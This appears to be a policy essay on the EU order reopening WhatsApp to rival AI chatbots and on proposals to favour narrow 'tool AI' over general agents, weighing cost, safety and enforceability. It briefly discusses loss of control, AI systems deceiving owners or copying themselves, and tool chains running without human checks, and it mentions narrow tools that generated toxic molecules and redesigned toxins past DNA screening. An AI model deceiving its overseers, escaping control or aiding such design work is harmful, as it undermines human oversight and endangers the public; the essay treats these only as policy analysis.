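*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports Meta's complaint that the Commission was letting some of the world's largest companies use for free a product that European businesses paid for. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, which is advising Meta. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. It rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The main investigation continues.

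The order doesn't mean that every platform must admit general assistants. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that competition lawyers treat withdrawing access differently from never granting it. A dominant company that refuses access from the start usually breaks the law only if its rivals can't do without that access. Meta had given its rivals access and then withdrew it, which makes an abuse easier to prove.

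Meta's complaint about unequal treatment has since become stronger. On 1 October 2026 it resumed charging businesses for replies to customers, according to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), while providers of general assistants still pay nothing in the EU. An airline therefore pays when its help desk answers a German traveller's question about baggage, but OpenAI pays nothing when ChatGPT answers it. This odd result follows from an order meant only to preserve competition until the Commission decides the case. Meta still bars general assistants in most of the world, admitting them only where the law requires it.

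### The same assistants under three rules

The rules treat similar systems quite differently, as these four cases show:

| System | Is its model general-purpose under the AI Act? | Is it a companion chatbot in California? | Did WhatsApp's October 2025 terms allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline help desk on a general model | Yes | No, if people use it only for customer service | Yes |
| French tutor with a friendly persona, on a general model | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
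| Open chatbot on a general model | Yes | Probably | No |
| Large model that only transcribes speech | No | No | Only as a minor part of another service |

The French tutor and the help desk each do one job, but only the help desk benefits from being "narrow" in California and on WhatsApp. The transcription model is the narrowest of the four in competence, yet an AI company still couldn't have offered it as a stand-alone WhatsApp bot. The purposes of the rules explain these outcomes. The EU wants information about models that many products depend on, California wants to protect people who confide in machines, and Meta had a rival product to protect. A government that wanted to favour "narrow AI" in general would first have to choose what "narrow" means, and Meta's terms show that a company can choose a meaning that suits its own business.

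### The case for tools

Several writers think governments should encourage narrow AI and stop companies from building the most capable general systems. One is the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), he opposes building AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people, which he thinks would end up replacing people. He wants companies to build "tool AI" instead, meaning systems that lack that combination and stay under human control.

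Max Tegmark, another physicist and a co-founder of the institute, made a similar case in "The Hopium Wars", an essay from October 2024. He describes tool AI as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. The term is older than either essay. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted tools, which work out an answer and show it to a person, with agents, which act on the answer themselves.

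Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as a more detailed alternative to a single general agent. He started from how AI development already worked, with people and software producing many separate systems for separate jobs. As AI automates more of that work, he argued, it could produce new services faster and faster, including services that design other services. Together they could do any task people want done, so society would get the abilities of general AI without any one system that has them all and pursues its own goals.

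These writers each mean something slightly different by narrowness. Aguirre would accept general systems of roughly human ability. Drexler would accept a translation service with broad knowledge of the world, as long as its task ends when it returns the translation. All of them would probably accept the airline's help desk, even though it runs on a general model.

Their shared argument depends on three claims: tools can deliver most of the benefits of AI, they are safer than general agents, and governments can enforce a preference for them.

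### How much of the benefit tools can deliver

*Engineering the future*, the chapter of Aguirre's essay on what to build instead, argues that AI can do incredible good and that people can have the benefits without the risks if it remains a tool. The usual example is AlphaFold, which only predicts protein structures. Restricted assistants have also helped support staff and customers, but most of the recent ones depend on a general model, so they support a ban on general products far better than a ban on general models. Someone who counts these assistants among the benefits of tools can't also propose to stop companies from building general models.

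Aguirre avoids this problem by proposing a high cap on the computing that anyone may use to train a model, such as 10²⁷ FLOP. That is ten thousand times the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model, so the help desk could easily keep its model. The cap would mean giving up the benefits of systems more capable than it allows, and nobody has measured how large those benefits would be.

A stricter preference for specialised models would cost more. Suppose a specialised system costs £200,000 to build and 0.1p each time somebody uses it. Setting up a general model for the same task costs £20,000, and each use costs 1p. The specialised system becomes cheaper after this many uses:

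(£200,000 − £20,000) / (£0.01 − £0.001) = 20 million

A telephone company that transcribes its calls might recover the cost of a specialised system in a few months, but an insurer that wants help with claims for damaged cellos handles too few of them to ever do so. Most organisations have a few high-volume tasks and many rare ones, and for the rare ones a general model costs less, even if a specialised system would do each task slightly better.

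Limiting a system's autonomy also has drawbacks. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that agents will tend to outcompete tools because they save people the time of approving each step, and because a system that chooses its own actions can learn more efficiently. If a storm strands 10,000 passengers, an assistant that rebooks them itself is much more useful than one that drafts 10,000 suggestions for a dozen employees to review. The airline could still require approval for anything expensive or hard to reverse, and accept some delay in those cases.

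The claim that narrow systems can deliver the benefits of AI is therefore strong for stable, valuable tasks with a clear measure of success, such as predicting protein shapes or the weather, but weak for the many small, varied tasks of office work. Whether narrow systems can deliver most of the benefit depends on how one values these two kinds of task. A cure for a serious disease, for example, could be worth more than a large amount of time saved on paperwork.

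### Whether tools are safer

A system that can only choose chess moves can't deceive its owner or copy itself to another computer. Engineers can also test it more thoroughly than a general one, because they know what it is for. These are good reasons to expect that people are less likely to lose control of a narrow system, which is the risk that worries Aguirre most. But he acknowledges in *Keep the Future Human* that even the limited systems he favours "would still pose many risks".

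Some of the most worrying tools are very narrow. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had changed a program that designs medicines so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The program couldn't do unrelated tasks such as holding a conversation or booking a flight, but within six hours it had generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers didn't make any of them.

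Biology raises the same problem. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that protein-design software could rewrite known toxins so that some of the checks used by synthetic DNA suppliers no longer recognised them. They worked only on computers and helped the suppliers repair the checks, which then caught most of the dangerous designs. A person still needs skill, equipment and materials to turn a design into a weapon, so these studies show only that a narrow tool can help with a dangerous step.

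A rule based on generality would miss such tools. Evo 2, released in 2025 by the Arc Institute and its partners, generates DNA sequences. Training it took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some twenty times the EU threshold, but it doesn't produce language or pictures and does little outside biology, so it would probably fall outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Its makers voluntarily excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data.

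President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It treated one kind of narrow model as more worrying than a general model trained with the same amount of computation. This made sense because the harm a tool can do depends on its subject as well as its breadth. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

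Restricting how people may use a general model improves safety even less, because the model keeps its other abilities. Such a restriction would do little to reassure a government worried about loss of control.

### Many tools together

Drexler's proposal also raises the question of when a collection of tools becomes a general system. A company could connect separate programs for searching the web, writing code, sending emails and making payments. A fifth program could then take an instruction to increase profits, break it into steps, and pass each step to one of the others. Although each program has a limited job, together they can do a great deal of office work and keep going without a person.

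Drexler anticipated this, and his report's subtitle describes comprehensive services *as* general intelligence. He argued that the services together need not behave like a single agent if people decide what the services are for and check the results at important points. That depends on people wanting to keep those checks, and the company in the example has a reason to remove them because each one slows the work.

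A rule applied to models one at a time could miss the combination. Ten specialised models that each took 5 × 10²² FLOP to train would all stay below the EU's threshold, although their total is five times the threshold. In practice this loophole is smaller than it looks, because the fifth program has to understand an open-ended instruction, choose among tools and cope with unexpected results, and so far developers have almost always used a general language model for that. A rule on general models would therefore still cover the most important part of the system, though it might stop working if somebody found a way to coordinate tools without a general model.

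### Whether governments could enforce a preference

Aguirre wants hard limits on computing and strict legal liability for companies whose systems combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Computing is practical to regulate because training the largest models takes a great deal of electricity and many thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that the limits would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think".

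Training compute is a poor measure of generality. The EU's guidelines already need exceptions to exclude large transcription models and include broad models that fall below the threshold. The measure also goes out of date. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for four years, developers could reach the same performance with one sixty-fourth of the compute. A fixed cap would gradually let through the systems it was meant to stop, so regulators would have to keep lowering it against the wishes of companies that had planned around the old one.

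Regulators could instead test directly what a model can do. They would have to decide which abilities make a model too general, and developers might miss abilities that users later discover. A rule about permitted use is the easiest to write, but also the easiest to get around, because turning a help-desk bot into an open chatbot may only require deleting its instructions.

Liability looks more promising for favouring tools, since it doesn't require regulators to classify every system in advance. If a company has to pay for any harm its autonomous general system causes, it has a reason to choose a smaller tool wherever one would do. But courts can only award damages after the harm is done, which is no help with a catastrophe, and a country with strict liability may lose business to one without it.

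Enforcement therefore seems feasible for a few very large training projects, but much less so for the thousands of companies that adapt existing models. Aguirre's proposal suits these limits fairly well because it concentrates on the largest systems, but a general preference for narrow AI in every office would not.

### Against the chatbot as the default

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, object to the industry's concentration on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and want AI to take other forms. They argue that a search engine lists several sources a reader can compare, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer that hides the choices behind it and discourages disagreement. They think that people who rely on such answers gradually lose the habit of working through problems themselves.

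They would like more tools with defined inputs and outputs that a person can inspect. A user might move a slider and watch how a forecast changes, or ask about a set of documents and get citations to them, as in Google's NotebookLM. They also want developers to build AI from separate components that others can audit and replace. Where a chatbot remains, it could offer several answers when a question has more than one good answer.

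This is mainly an objection to the interface, which can be changed without making the model narrower. NotebookLM, for example, runs on a general model. Many of the harms that Ghosh and colleagues describe, such as data centres' use of water and electricity, would also continue if people used the same models through sliders. They admit that some of these problems existed before chatbots, but their paper argues from other people's studies and can't show how much the conversational form adds to them.

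Ghosh and colleagues explicitly exclude customer-service bots and other specialised agents from their criticism, but one of their examples of lost jobs is LimeChat, an Indian company that aims to replace over 80 per cent of customer service agents. The exclusion also seems too generous. A help desk built on a language model also gives a single confident answer, and New York's business chatbot misled people about the law this way. A link to the rule an answer relies on, or a form showing the date and fare before the customer pays, would make the answer easier to check than limiting the subject does.

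Their most practical suggestion is that governments encourage task-specific tools through public purchasing, by requiring systems bought for public offices, schools and hospitals to be transparent and to fit well with existing work. A benefits office could ask suppliers to show where each answer comes from and to prove that their system does the job better than a simpler one. The office could do this without defining general intelligence or banning anything, and it could still buy a general model with good restrictions if that were the best tool.
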